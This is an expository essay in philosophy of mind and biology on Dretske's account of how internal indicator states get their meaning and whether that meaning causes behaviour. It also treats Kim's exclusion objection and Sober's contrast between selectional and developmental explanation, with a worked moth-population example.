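# Selectional and developmental explanations of what internal states mean and cause

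## Internal indicators and the worry that their meaning does nothing

In the philosophy of mind and of biology, an indicator is a state inside an animal or a machine that occurs when some condition holds in the world outside. Many indicators also cause behaviour. In some moths, for example, a nerve cell in the ear fires when the cry of a hunting bat reaches it, and the firing causes the moth to fold its wings and dive. We would naturally say that the firing means "bat". But the firing presumably acts on the moth's nerves and muscles through its electrical and chemical properties, and it would act on them in the same way whatever it meant. This raises the worry that its meaning makes no difference to the dive.

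Philosophers who think the firing's meaning does matter usually appeal to how the moth came to have its wiring. A selectional explanation explains the make-up of a group by which members stayed in it and which dropped out, as when moths that dived survived and bats ate those that did not. A developmental explanation explains a trait of one individual by what happened to that individual. The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that the difference between these two kinds of explanation determines whether a state's meaning helps explain behaviour. In his notation, C is the internal state (the firing), M is the movement or other output that it causes (the dive), and F is the external condition (a bat nearby).

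### Indication

Dretske calls the basic relation between C and F "indication." C indicates F when, under given background conditions and laws of nature, C occurs only if F holds. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, states this as a probability, P(F | C, k) = 1, where k stands for the fixed background conditions. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, says instead that if F had not occurred, C would not have occurred.

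Indicators are common, and most are of no use to anyone. A stump with twelve rings indicates that the tree lived for twelve years, and it indicated this before anybody counted the rings. A fuel gauge's needle indicates how much fuel is in the tank, and a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door.

All of these indicator relations hold only under certain background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that a tree may fail to add a ring in a year of very bad weather, so twelve rings indicate twelve years only where the weather has been normal. In Dretske's neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicates a person because only people press doorbells. Stich imagines another neighbourhood where this fails because animals regularly lean on the buttons. An animal's internal indicators may likewise be reliable only in its natural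 habitat.

This dependence on the surroundings sometimes leaves it unclear what a state indicates. Stich's example is a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the noxious substance. The internal state that controls the bird's avoidance indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common and the bird cannot tell the two apart. If viceroys gradually become rarer across a region, Stich sees no principled way to say where the bird's state starts to indicate monarchs alone.

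A single state also indicates many things at once. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of a tree whose fifth ring is unusually wide. The ring indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year and, if the tree stood in a dry region, may also indicate that rainfall was high that year. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation, which is looser than Ludwig's definition. The stricter definition is better to keep in mind because a central claim about indication, that it cannot be false, depends on it.

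### How error becomes possible

Suppose a short circuit rings the doorbell when nobody is at the door. Under the definition, the ringing indicates that current is flowing through the bell, not that there is a visitor, because in these conditions the bell can ring without one. The bell has therefore not indicated anything falsely. Feser (2010) uses Dretske's example of a malfunctioning doorbell to make the same point about natural signs in general: they cannot misrepresent anything, because they stand for whatever in fact causes them. If the spots on a child's face really are a sign of measles, the child must have measles, whereas the sentence "the child has measles" keeps its meaning even when the child is healthy.

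A person can believe that there is beer in the fridge when there is none, and a theory of belief must allow for such errors. Indication alone is therefore not enough for representation, so Dretske adds the notion of a function. A state has the function of indicating F when indicating F is its job, which it can fail to do. A fuel gauge with a jammed needle still has the job of indicating the fuel level. If it reads "full" when the tank is empty, it fails to indicate the level and misrepresents the tank as full. On Dretske's account, a state's meaning, or content, is whatever it has the function of indicating.

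Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives the example of his cat Zoey. An internal state of the cat occurs when she hears food pouring into her dish, and it makes her come running. One day the sound of pouring marbles sets off the same state. If the state merely indicated something, it would indicate food or marbles, and the cat would have made no mistake. But if the state has the function of indicating food, it has failed to perform that function, and the cat has represented marbles as food. Because the function stays fixed when the surroundings change, it can provide a standard for error that indication alone cannot.

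Philosophers commonly trace such functions to design, natural selection or learning. In a thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its bending indicates the temperature, so the strip has the function of indicating temperature. Lockery and Stich observe that this case does little to help a theory of mind, since the strip owes its function to the engineer's beliefs and purposes, which are what the theory was meant to explain. Selection and learning don't require an engineer. The moth's firing might have its function because ancestors in which such firing led to a dive left more offspring. Zoey's state might have its function because running at that sound earned her food when she was a kitten.

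Critics doubt that functions are precise enough to determine what a state means. Stich describes a dog, Fido, whose master beats him when drunk. The master always fumbles with the lock when he is drunk, and after some painful experience Fido hides in the basement at the sound. The state that sends him there indicates a certain noise, but also that the master is fumbling with the lock, that he is drunk, that he is in a vicious mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. Dretske offered no analysis of functions in the book, and Stich found that his own intuitions could not settle which of these it is the state's function to indicate. If nothing settles this, it is also unclear when the state is in error. On an evening when the master is sober but fumbles with the lock because his hands are cold, Fido's state is false if it means "drunk" and true if it means "fumbling".

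Dretske had an answer to part of this, which Richardson sets out. Certain marine bacteria contain magnetosomes, small magnetic structures that align them with the earth's field. By swimming along the field, they move down and away from surface water, whose oxygen would kill them. Somebody holding a magnet nearby can lead such a bacterium up to its death. If the bacterium has only this one sensor, nothing decides whether it has misrepresented where the oxygen is or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. But suppose it also had a sensor for the brighter light near the surface, and either sensor could steer it. Neither cue would then be necessary, and the common factor would be the oxygen. A critic can reply that the state now has the function of indicating "this magnetic direction or that brightness". Dretske responds by turning to animals that learn by association.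 Such an animal can keep adding cues to the list, so the list changes over its life, but the meaning of the state presumably does not, so the meaning cannot be the list.

The argument is weakest at the word "presumably", because anyone willing to say that the meaning shifts a little with every new cue can resist it. The argument also doesn't help with the bacterium as it actually is, so learning already has a special place in Dretske's account of error, apart from any role it may have in explaining behaviour. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Indication and adaptation* (1992), concluded that Dretske's attempt to join correlation with function fails to produce representation, though he thought that parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreement on how to pick out the causes that fix a state's content.

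Even without agreement on which theory of meaning is right, we can assume that the firing in the moth means "bat" and ask whether that meaning has any effect.

### Why meaning can seem idle

Dretske introduces the difficulty with an example that Lockery and Stich retell. Asked why he went to the kitchen, Dretske would say that he was thirsty and thought there was still a beer in the fridge. But his legs moved because muscles contracted, and the muscles contracted because of electrical impulses from his nervous system. A complete biological account of those impulses would seem to explain every step he took without any reference to beer, so it is unclear what his belief about the beer is left to explain.

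The belief can be a brain state that helps cause the steps without its meaning helping to cause them. Dretske illustrates this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness. It would have broken just the same if she had sung a nonsense syllable, or a word with the opposite meaning, at the same pitch and volume.

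A property of a cause is causally relevant to an effect when the cause produces the effect because it has that property. The sound in the example has both a pitch and a meaning, but only the pitch is causally relevant to the shattering. A rough test is to imagine the cause without the property but otherwise unchanged, and ask whether the effect would still follow.

Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes a blunter comparison from an essay that Dretske published in 1990. On the view that troubled Dretske, the fact that a state is a belief is as irrelevant to what a person does as the fact that a brick came from Hoboken is to its breaking a window. Lalor adds a comparison with money that is common among philosophers. A shopkeeper accepts a twenty-dollar bill because of how it looks. Whether the bill is genuine depends on where it came from, but a good forgery buys just as much. Money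 is a closer parallel to meaning than a singer's words and notes, which have little to do with each other, because a bill's look and its genuineness usually go together. Even so, only the look causes the shopkeeper to accept the bill.

The general worry arises because the facts that fix C's meaning differ from those that fix its effects. Whether C indicates F depends on how C is related to things outside the body, and whether C has the function of indicating F also depends on the past. Examining the moth's nerve cell, however closely, would reveal neither fact. The muscles respond to the impulses that reach them, and those impulses depend on the cell's physical state and connections. A second moth with the same cell, connections and firing would therefore fold its wings in the same way, even if its firing had never had anything to do with bats. In the extreme case, the second moth is a physical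 duplicate with no history at all. Since the movement is the same without the meaning, the meaning seems to contribute nothing to it. Philosophers call a property that is idle in this way epiphenomenal, and Jerry Fodor, one of the chief critics of Dretske's theory of content, named the fear that meaning is such a property "epiphobia".

Lalor thinks the argument wrongly assumes that what a mental state can do depends only on what is inside the head. His example is a man who wants briquettes for his grill but cannot say what they are made of. He looks up a dealer in the phone book and relies on the dealer to know. In a community where people use the word "briquettes" for something else, a man in the same bodily condition would want and bring home a different product. Lalor argues that if the behaviour to be explained is "buying briquettes", its causes include the phone book and the dealer,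 which a description of the man's brain alone leaves out.

The point is a good one for behaviour described in that way, but it helps less with the moth. If we describe the dive as "escaping a bat", then a moth that dives at the sound of a loudspeaker has done something different. But both moths folded their wings, and the new description mentions the bat without showing that the meaning of C made any difference to that movement.

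Colin Allen, whose argument Lalor also discusses, objects to inferring that what is possible in any one case is possible in all cases at once. A shopkeeper may accept any one forged bill, but it does not follow that all bills could be forged and still be accepted. If the police did not keep most forgers in check, shopkeepers would stop taking paper money, so a bill can buy things only if most bills are genuine. Allen suggests that, in the same way, any one brain state might lack its meaning and still have its usual effects, while the effects of the whole type depend on most of its instances having the meaning. Lalor doubts that this works for most meanings. Still, the example of the bills shows that a property can matter to the effects of a type even if it makes no difference in any single case, and the argument about the second moth considered only one firing at a time.

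### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that meaning matters to behaviour may have any of three claims in mind:

- C has a meaning.
- C, which has a meaning, causes M.
- C causes M because of what C means.

A successful theory of indicator functions would support the claim that C has a meaning. Neuroscience can support the claim that C causes M by tracing the path from the ear to the wings. Together, these claims leave open whether C causes M because of what C means. It might not, just as the soprano's word has a meaning but breaks the glass only because of its sound.

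Being able to predict behavior from a state's meaning does not show that the meaning causes the behavior. An observer who knows that the firing means "bat" can predict the dive quite well, even if the meaning plays no part in causing it. Lalor describes an early position of Fodor's on which meaning is useful only for prediction. On this view, the physical properties of brain states do all the causing, but they correspond to the states' meanings, so a psychologist can use the meanings to predict what people will do.

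The same gap has caused problems for other theories of mind. Donald Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, so mental events have physical effects. His critics objected that, on his view, the events might have those effects through their physical properties alone, and their being mental would make no difference. *An Idle Threat* (Raymont 1999) defends Davidson against this charge. Both sides accept that a thought moves the body, but they disagree about whether it does so because it is a thought.

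Dretske's question about meaning is of this kind. He raised it in *Explaining Behavior* and returned to it in the 1990 essay. There he described the prevailing wisdom among materialists that, even with a good theory of what gives a brain state its meaning, the facts behind that meaning would turn out to be irrelevant to explaining what the state does. He accepted that brain states have meanings and move the body, and he set out to show that in some animals they move it because of what they mean.

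## Why a state's meaning must explain what the state causes

Meaning seems unnecessary for explaining what an animal does, because physiology seems able to explain every movement the animal makes. Dretske first replied that psychologists have to explain behaviour, which he took to be the process in which an internal state C causes a movement M, rather than the movement itself. On this view, the moth's dive is the process in which the nerve cell makes the wings fold, not the folding alone.

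### Behaviour as a process

Dretske starts from the difference between asking why my arm rose, which is a question about the cause of an event, and asking why I raised it, which is a question about something I did. Ludwig points out that my arm rises whenever I raise it, but it can also rise without my raising it, for instance when somebody else lifts it. Lockery and Stich give the case of a rat that presses a lever with its paw. If the experimenter moves the paw instead, it may follow exactly the same path, but the rat has not done anything.

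The same movement can be behaviour in one case and not in another, and only its cause can make the difference. Dretske concludes that the internal cause is part of the behaviour. The behaviour may also extend beyond the body. Lifting a cup, for example, is a process that runs from a brain state through the arm to the rising of the cup.

One can accept the contrast between the two questions without concluding that behaviour is a process that contains its cause. Behaviour might instead be a movement with a certain kind of cause, just as sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, though the sun is not part of the burn. Either way, Dretske's argument requires only that "Why does C cause M?" is a good question and that its answer may differ from the answer to "Why did M occur?"

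### Triggering and structuring causes

Ludwig uses the thermostat in his house to show how the answers can differ. It turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets off the process at a particular time. But it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does this because somebody once ran a wire from it to the heater. Dretske calls running the wire the structuring cause, since it arranged the system so that the trigger has this effect.

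Lockery and Stich use a stranger case to separate the two. You are at a friend's home on a warming day when the garage door opens. Your friend explains that the heat bent a metal strip in the thermostat, the strip closed a circuit, and the current started the door's motor. You could learn every physical detail and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps somebody connected them as a joke. Each of these answers would explain the connection without filling a gap in the physical sequence.

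A structuring cause has its effect by producing a condition that the trigger needs. The electrician's act of connecting the wire was the triggering cause of the link between the thermostat and the heater. It is a structuring cause only in relation to what the thermostat does later. Ludwig therefore notes that anyone who calls an event a structuring cause must specify the effect and the background condition that the event produced.

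Writers do not all use "structuring cause" in the same way. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, defines structuring causes as events that cause a trigger to produce its effect. But in his example, where moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, the structuring causes are "hardware and programming conditions", which are not obviously events. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* treats the thermostat's wiring as the structuring cause, whereas Ludwig names the act of installing it. Dretske's argument needs Ludwig's reading. The wiring is a physical feature of the thermostat as it is now, and examining it would not reveal what the strip means, just as examining the moth's nerve would not reveal anything about bats, so what the strip indicates could only matter to how the wiring came about.

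Some critics doubt that we are asking about structuring causes when we ask why somebody acted. Dretske can explain why states like C cause movements like M. But according to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics commonly complained that they wanted an account of what meaning contributes each time a particular mental state moves a particular body. Ludwig adds that we are seldom curious about people's distant past when we ask for their reasons. If we became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by his beliefs and desires.

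Ludwig calls this an intuition and does not rest his case on it. Dretske could answer that a man without a history has no beliefs, even if it would be natural to say he does. The complaint about particular cases is harder to answer, because the connection between the moth's ear and its wings is already in place when the moth dives tonight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* remarks, it seems odd that meaning should matter only to what happened long before the act. Past events can explain present ones. If somebody connected the garage door to the thermostat as a joke, the joke is part of why the door opened this afternoon. But most people would expect a belief to play a different role.

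### What the requirement says

Dretske can now say what it would take for meaning to matter:

**C's meaning is causally relevant to behaviour only if the fact that C indicates F is a structuring cause of C's causing M.**

An internal state C indicates a condition F and causes a movement M. For C's meaning to matter, the fact that C indicates F has to help explain why C causes M. Lockery and Stich reproduce Dretske's diagram of this requirement from *Explaining Behavior*, where "explains" labels the link from indicating to causing. In the moth, the fact that the firing indicates bats would have to be part of the reason why such firing came to fold the wings.

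The requirement is about what an internal state C indicates, but Dretske identifies C's meaning with what C has the function of indicating. He links the two by holding that C acquires the function of indicating a condition F when C becomes connected to a movement M because it indicates F. Ludwig argues that this makes the explanation circular.

### Why weaker conditions fail

A simpler condition, that C indicates F and also causes M, would not be enough. Suppose a man repairing his doorbell needs a piece of metal to bridge a gap in the circuit, and uses a strip from an old thermostat because it is the right length. On hot days the strip bends away from the contact and the bell stops working. The bending indicates heat and also silences the bell, so it meets the simpler condition. But the man chose the strip only for its length, and would have preferred one that did not bend. The fact that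 the bending indicates heat therefore does not help explain why it silences the bell.

A reliable correlation between a state's meaning and its causal role is not enough for the meaning to explain what the state causes. A banknote's look and its genuineness usually go together, but a shopkeeper would also accept a good forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a similar example from Fodor, a vending machine that takes quarters. Nearly everything that works the machine is a genuine quarter, but a good counterfeit would work it too.

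The same machine also illustrates the relation Dretske wants between meaning and behaviour. Its makers designed it to accept discs with certain physical features because nearly all discs with those features are quarters. If slugs had been as common as coins, the makers would have designed it differently. So the fact that such discs are usually genuine helps explain why the machine accepts them, though it makes no difference to what happens after a particular disc drops into the slot.

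A more demanding condition is that the effect would not have occurred if the cause had lacked its meaning. Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer proposed such a test in 1987, in defence of Davidson. It requires that one event cause another, that the effect would have lacked a certain feature if the cause had lacked a certain property, and that the property and the feature be logically and metaphysically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample based on Dretske's soprano, who sings the word "shatter" and shatters a glass. In this version, God had decided to keep the glass whole if the word had meant anything else. The glass would therefore not have shattered without that meaning, so her singing passes the test, even though it was the pitch of the note that broke the glass.

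The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a statement about what would have happened needs something in the world to make it true. In the soprano's case, God's decision makes the statement true, and the meaning of the word contributes nothing. Dretske requires, more specifically, that C would not have come to cause M if C had not indicated F, and that this is true because of how C and M became connected.

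### The thermostat's borrowed meaning

An ordinary thermostat seems to meet the requirement, since an engineer connected its metal strip to the furnace because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. Dretske did not stop with thermostats, because he wanted more than this requirement.

The problem is again that the strip has its job because of the engineer's beliefs and purposes. If she had picked up a defective strip that bends at random and thought it was a good one, she would still have connected it to the furnace. If the strip had been a perfect indicator of temperature but she had not known it, she would have left it in the drawer. In both cases, her belief about the strip determines whether she connects it, and what the strip really indicates matters only insofar as it has shaped that belief.

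Dretske therefore treats the strip's meaning as borrowed. Richardson likewise distinguishes the meaning of books and works of art, which derives from the people who use them, from the meaning of brain states, which is supposed to derive from nobody. The strip's function can still be real, since a thermostat that turns on the furnace in a heatwave has gone wrong, whoever gave it the job. But the thermostat cannot help to explain how meaning comes to matter in the first place. We accept that the strip's meaning helped to structure the thermostat only because we already accept that the engineer's belief moved her hands because of what it meant. Somebody who doubted that any belief moves the body in this way would also doubt that the strip's meaning helped to structure the thermostat.

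If Dretske explained the engineer's belief by appealing to another designer, he would face the same question about that designer. He needs a case in which C comes to cause M because C indicates F, without the help of anyone who knows that C indicates F. According to Lockery and Stich, the claim that simple animals provide such cases is a central step in his project. Dretske proposes learning by reward as such a case.

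### Kim's objection

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a difficulty that would remain even if Dretske found such a case. In his essay *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (1991), Kim notes that Dretske follows Davidson in holding that reasons explain behaviour by causing it. This puts reasons in competition with any other causes that already account for the behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the general argument in a version by Stephen Yablo, which runs roughly as follows:

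1. If one property of a cause is sufficient to produce an effect, no other property is relevant to that effect, unless the effect is overdetermined, as when two bullets kill a man at the same moment.
2. For every physical effect, some physical property is sufficient to produce it.
3. Mental properties are distinct from these physical properties.
4. So mental properties are irrelevant to physical effects.

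Suppose Ludwig raises his arm to switch on his computer because he wants to write a paper. If nerve impulses are sufficient to make his arm rise, his wish seems to play no part in causing the movement. It is hard to believe that every human action has two separate and sufficient causes, so the nerve impulses appear to rule out the wish as a cause. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim as saying that a single event can have "at most one complete and independent causal explanation".

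Dretske can accept this principle, because he denies that physiology and reasons explain the same thing. The nerve impulses explain why the arm rose, and the reasons explain why a state of that kind makes arms rise. Philosophers call this a dual explanandum strategy, an "explanandum" being the thing to be explained. Dretske concedes that C triggers M solely through its physical make-up, so C's meaning plays no part in setting off the movement.

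The reply works only if physiologists cannot explain why C causes M, but they can. C causes M because certain nerve fibres run from one part of the brain to another, and those fibres took their present form because of earlier chemical changes in the brain. Ludwig objects that physiological explanations are as easy to find for structuring causes as for triggering causes. If a complete physical explanation of M leaves no role for reasons, a complete physical explanation of the wiring should leave none either. Dretske has moved the competition between reasons and physical explanations from the movement to the earlier time when the brain acquired its connections.

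Kim makes this point as a dilemma, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If some of the behaviour has a cause that is irreducibly mental, and therefore not physical, then physical causes are not sufficient for all physical effects. If none of it does, the original problem returns.

Dretske can safely reject the first option. When C indicates F, one physical condition goes together with another, as a nerve's firing goes with the presence of a bat, and nothing non-physical is involved. The second option does threaten him. While a brain is forming its connections, its parts seem to respond only to what is happening in and next to them. A nerve cell changes when certain chemicals reach it, and it would change in the same way if they arrived for a reason unrelated to bats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Dretske might answer that the connection to M would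 not have formed if C had not gone together with F. His view would then depend on a counterfactual test like Lepore and Loewer's, which the soprano's meaning passed even though the pitch produced the effect.

The move to an earlier time does help him in one respect, though. A muscle responds to the impulse that reaches it now, whether or not a bat is there. But a connection can take many occasions to form, and what happens on each may depend on what was outside the animal at the time. A full physical history of the connection would then have to mention bats as well as chemicals. This does not yet show that the general fact that C indicates F explained anything beyond what the particular occasions explain. But it does mean that a complete physical explanation need not be confined to the inside of the head, although the worry about meaning tends to rest on the assumption that it must be.

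Ludwig would instead answer Kim by denying that the two explanations are independent. The solidity of his desk explains why his computer does not sink through it, and so do the electrical forces between the two surfaces. Nobody thinks these explanations compete, since the desk's microscopic structure explains its solidity. Ludwig hopes that physiology will explain the causal role of reasons in a similar way, but admits that the details are missing. The comparison is less helpful if Dretske is right about meaning, because the desk's solidity depends on how the desk is built, whereas on his theory two physically identical moths could differ in what their firing means.

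According to Ludwig, Dretske later acknowledged that *Explaining Behavior* had not clearly separated two problems. The first is how psychological and physiological explanations of the same behaviour can both be true. The second is how a state's meaning can help to explain behaviour when it depends on things outside the body. Dretske agreed that his account should mainly address the second. Ludwig thinks this fits the book badly, because Dretske tied meaning to history there mainly so that psychological and physiological explanations could both be true. But the narrower aim suits the theory better. Explaining how C became connected to M doesn't give Dretske a general answer to Kim, but it directs attention to a process in which conditions outside the animal could make a difference.

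## Selectional and developmental explanations

Natural selection is the most familiar explanation of how the moth's ear cell came to be connected to its wings, but it is less clear whether it explains anything about a particular moth. The philosopher Elliott Sober raised the problem in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with an example about a classroom.

### Sober's classroom

Every child in a classroom reads at third-grade level because the school admits only children who can. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but it doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, does. He could already read that well when he applied, and he would have read just as well if the school had admitted everybody or had rejected him under a stricter rule. To explain Sam's reading, we would have to look at his own past, where we might find that his grandmother taught him.

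The admission rule explains why all the children in the room can read, but not why Sam, who is one of them, can read, because the rule affects only who is in the room. This can look like a trick because some explanations would cover both facts. If a teacher had taught a roomful of children who could not read, her lessons would explain why they all can now and also why Sam can.

Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, gives a similar case. Rose strongly prefers blue eyes to brown, which explains why her partners, as a group, have all had blue eyes. But her preference doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes, since he had them before she met him and would have them whatever she preferred. The example suggests testing whether the individual's trait would have been different under a different rule of selection. This test is easy to apply to Sam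 and Thom because both existed before anybody selected them.

### Two contrastive questions

A "why" question often leaves a contrast unstated. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) quotes Sober's example of a man with a sweet tooth who is eating cake in a restaurant. His sweet tooth explains why he has a dessert, but not why he has cake rather than ice cream. Someone who asks "Why is he eating cake?" could want either explanation, and a good answer to one question may be useless for the other.

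"Why do the children in this room read at third-grade level?" is ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean either of these:

- **About the group:** why does the room contain readers rather than non-readers?
- **About the individual:** why is Sam a reader rather than a non-reader, and likewise for each of the others?

Selectional explanations apply only to the question about the group, and developmental explanations only to the question about Sam. Thirty biographies would explain how each of the thirty children learned to read, but not why these thirty are in the room and the non-readers from the same street are not.

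The question about the group compares the actual situation with one in which another child, who cannot read, sits in Sam's chair, while the question about Sam compares it with one in which Sam himself cannot read. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, applies this distinction to an organism O with an adaptation *a*. Selection may well explain why O is present with *a*, rather than a different but comparable organism without *a*. Sober denied that selection explains why O has *a* rather than O itself lacking *a*.

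This is narrower than the conclusion people usually credit to Sober, that natural selection does not explain why any organism has any of its traits. Helgeson calls that version "jarring" and traces part of the confusion to leaving out the words after "rather than". Sober wrote, for example, that selection may explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes rather than of other giraffes without long necks, but not why an individual giraffe has a long neck. But "Why does this giraffe have a long neck?" could mean "Why is there a long-necked giraffe here rather than a short-necked one?", and selection would be a good answer to that. The disagreement is only about why this same giraffe does not have a short neck.

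### Sorting a group and altering its members

Robert Nozick, Robert Cummins and others had made related observations in the 1970s, but Witteveen credits Sober with the first detailed defence of the view. Sober built on a contrast that the biologist Richard Lewontin had drawn a year earlier, in a 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books, between two ways in which a collection of things can change over time.

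In what he called transformational change, a collection changes because each of its members does. The Harvard class of 1950 is getting greyer and flabbier because every member is. The stars also change this way, each passing through a similar life from birth to burning out. In variational change, the members differ from the start, and the collection changes because some kinds last and multiply while others disappear. Houseflies became resistant to the insecticide DDT in this way. DDT didn't make any individual fly tougher, but some flies happened to carry mutations that made them less sensitive to it. When people sprayed DDT widely, the sensitive flies died and the resistant ones reproduced.

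Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, use the contrast between selectional and developmental explanations to show what was new in Darwin. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, an earlier evolutionary theorist, supposed that each giraffe stretched its neck towards the treetops and passed the longer neck on to its young. In his account, the species changes because individual giraffes change. Darwin replaced the stretching with sorting, which turns existing differences among animals into differences between earlier and later generations.

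Lewontin's contrast is about how groups change, while Sober's is about what a given fact explains. Both apply to cases like the houseflies. If a group changes purely by sorting, a complete account of the change need not describe a change in any member, so it is unclear how that account could explain why a particular member is one way rather than another.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that some moths reproduce asexually, so each offspring has the same wiring as its parent. At the start, 10% of them have wiring A, which connects the ear cell to the muscles so that the moth dives when the cell fires. In the rest, the cell fires but the moth doesn't dive. In each generation, 90% of the moths with wiring A and 60% of the others survive to reproduce, and all survivors have the same number of offspring.

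Let *p* be the share of moths that hatch with wiring A, *w*A their rate of survival, and *w*B the rate for the others. The share in the next generation, *p′*, is then

*p′* = *p* · *w*A / mean *w*, where mean *w* = *p* · *w*A + (1 − *p*) · *w*B.

The formula simply counts survivors. Out of 1,000 moths, 100 have wiring A, and 90 of these survive. Of the other 900, 540 survive. So 90 of the 630 survivors have wiring A, which is 14.3%, and their offspring hatch in the same proportion. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

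| Generation | Share hatching with wiring A | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.630 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.643 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.660 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.682 |

The ratio of moths with wiring A to the others grows by half each generation, since 0.9 divided by 0.6 is 1.5. Wiring A passes 50% after six generations and 99% after seventeen. Mean survival also rises, so the population gets better at escaping bats, although no single moth does, because each keeps the wiring it hatched with until it dies.

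The sorting accumulates over generations only because offspring inherit their parent's wiring. If one moth in ten hatched with wiring A regardless of its parent's wiring, bats would still raise wiring A's share to 14.3% among each generation's survivors, but the share would fall back to 10% at the next hatching.

A second hypothetical population consists of 1,000 long-lived moths. Each grows the connection between its ear and its muscles during adulthood, some earlier than others. A biologist counts the moths with wiring A on four occasions and finds 100, 143, 200 and 273. These shares are the same as before, although no moth has died or hatched. The biologist could not tell from the percentages alone which of the two populations she was studying.

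She could tell by following individual moths. In the second population, 173 moths lack wiring A at the first count and have it at the last, while the first population has no such moths. If she asks why one of the 173 has wiring A rather than its original wiring, the answer must be something that happened to that moth between the counts.

### What selection explains

Philosophers on both sides of the debate about Sober's claim agree that selection explains why the share of wiring A rose from 10% to 27.3%. They also agree that selection can explain why a type of trait spread and why it persists once it is common. For example, if mutations keep producing moths without the connection, bats will keep removing a larger share of them than of moths with it.

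According to Birch, the view that Sober defended even allows selection to help explain how new types of trait arise. Selection does not cause the mutation behind wiring A. But suppose a later mutation would make the dive faster and is equally likely to occur in any moth. If it occurs at the start, there is a 10% chance that it will be in a moth with wiring A, where it would be useful. After three generations, the chance is 27.3%. By making wiring A more common, selection has made a fast-diving moth more likely to appear.

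A trait's rising share does not show why it spread. The calculation would give the same result if moths with wiring A survived more often because they happened to have darker wings. In The New York Review of Books, Lewontin lists several ways in which a trait can become common without being useful. It may spread by luck in a small population, or because its gene sits on the same chromosome as a gene that selection favours. It may also be a side effect of something useful. We presumably have haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and the redness it gives our blood is a side effect. To show that wiring A spread because it makes moths dive away from bats, a biologist would need evidence that the diving saves them.

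If it does, the selectional explanation must include the fact that the ear cell fires when bats are near, because diving at random moments would not have saved many moths. What the firing indicates therefore helps explain why wiring A became common, but Dretske argued that this does not make the firing's meaning relevant to what any individual moth does.

According to the Negative View, selection cannot explain why a particular moth that hatched in generation 3 has wiring A rather than the other wiring. In Witteveen's formulation, if selection in a population has favoured one trait over another, that process cannot explain why any individual born there has the favoured trait rather than the other. Only inheritance and development can explain that. The moth has wiring A because its parent had it and passed it on, and the bats that ate its parent's neighbours seem to have played no part.

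The classroom is a close parallel for the moths that the bats sorted. The 90 survivors of generation 0 had wiring A before any bat came near them, just as Sam could read before he applied to the school. The parallel is weaker for their descendants. The moth in generation 3 did not exist while bats were sorting its ancestors, and it might never have existed if the sorting had gone differently. Karen Neander and other critics have argued that selection can explain the traits of such later individuals, and the debate has continued since 1988. Helgeson notes that the debate is conceptual rather than empirical, since both sides accept the same account of how the animals evolved.

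### What counts as developmental

A developmental explanation can include anything that made an individual have a trait, from the genes it inherited to its growth and learning. Levins and Lewontin point out that "development" once meant the unrolling of a pattern that was already there, and they reject that picture. In their view, an organism's genes, its surroundings, chance and the state it has already reached all contribute at every stage of its life.

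Their example is the eye of the fruit fly, which usually has about 1,000 light-receptor cells. A fly with the mutation Ultrabar has only about 100. Flies without such mutations grow about 1,100 cells at 15°C but only 750 at 30°C. Growing up in the heat may therefore explain why a certain fly has 750 cells rather than 1,100, and genes may explain why another has 100 rather than 1,000. Both explanations are developmental. Genes and temperature can also interact, so that neither has a fixed effect. Another mutation, Infrabar, also reduces the number of cells, but it responds to temperature in the opposite way to Ultrabar, and which of the two mutants has more cells depends on the temperature.

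Chance can also affect how an organism develops. A laboratory fly often has more eye cells or large hairs on one side of its body than on the other, though both sides have the same genes and grew in the same vial. Levins and Lewontin attribute this to small random events inside the fly. For instance, a cell that divides too early may produce an extra hair.

Sorting a group can affect how its members develop. Suppose Sam barely gets into the classroom, then becomes a much better reader because he spends his days among good readers. The admission rule now helps explain how well he reads. The philosopher Tim Lewens described a biological version, in which a trait develops normally in an animal only if enough of those around it have a certain trait, and selection keeps their number up. Witteveen classes such explanations as developmental because selection matters only through its effect on the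 surroundings in which the individual grows up. That seems right, since Sam's reading improved because of his classmates. But a developmental explanation can then involve selection, so the two kinds of explanation answer different questions but sometimes describe the same events.

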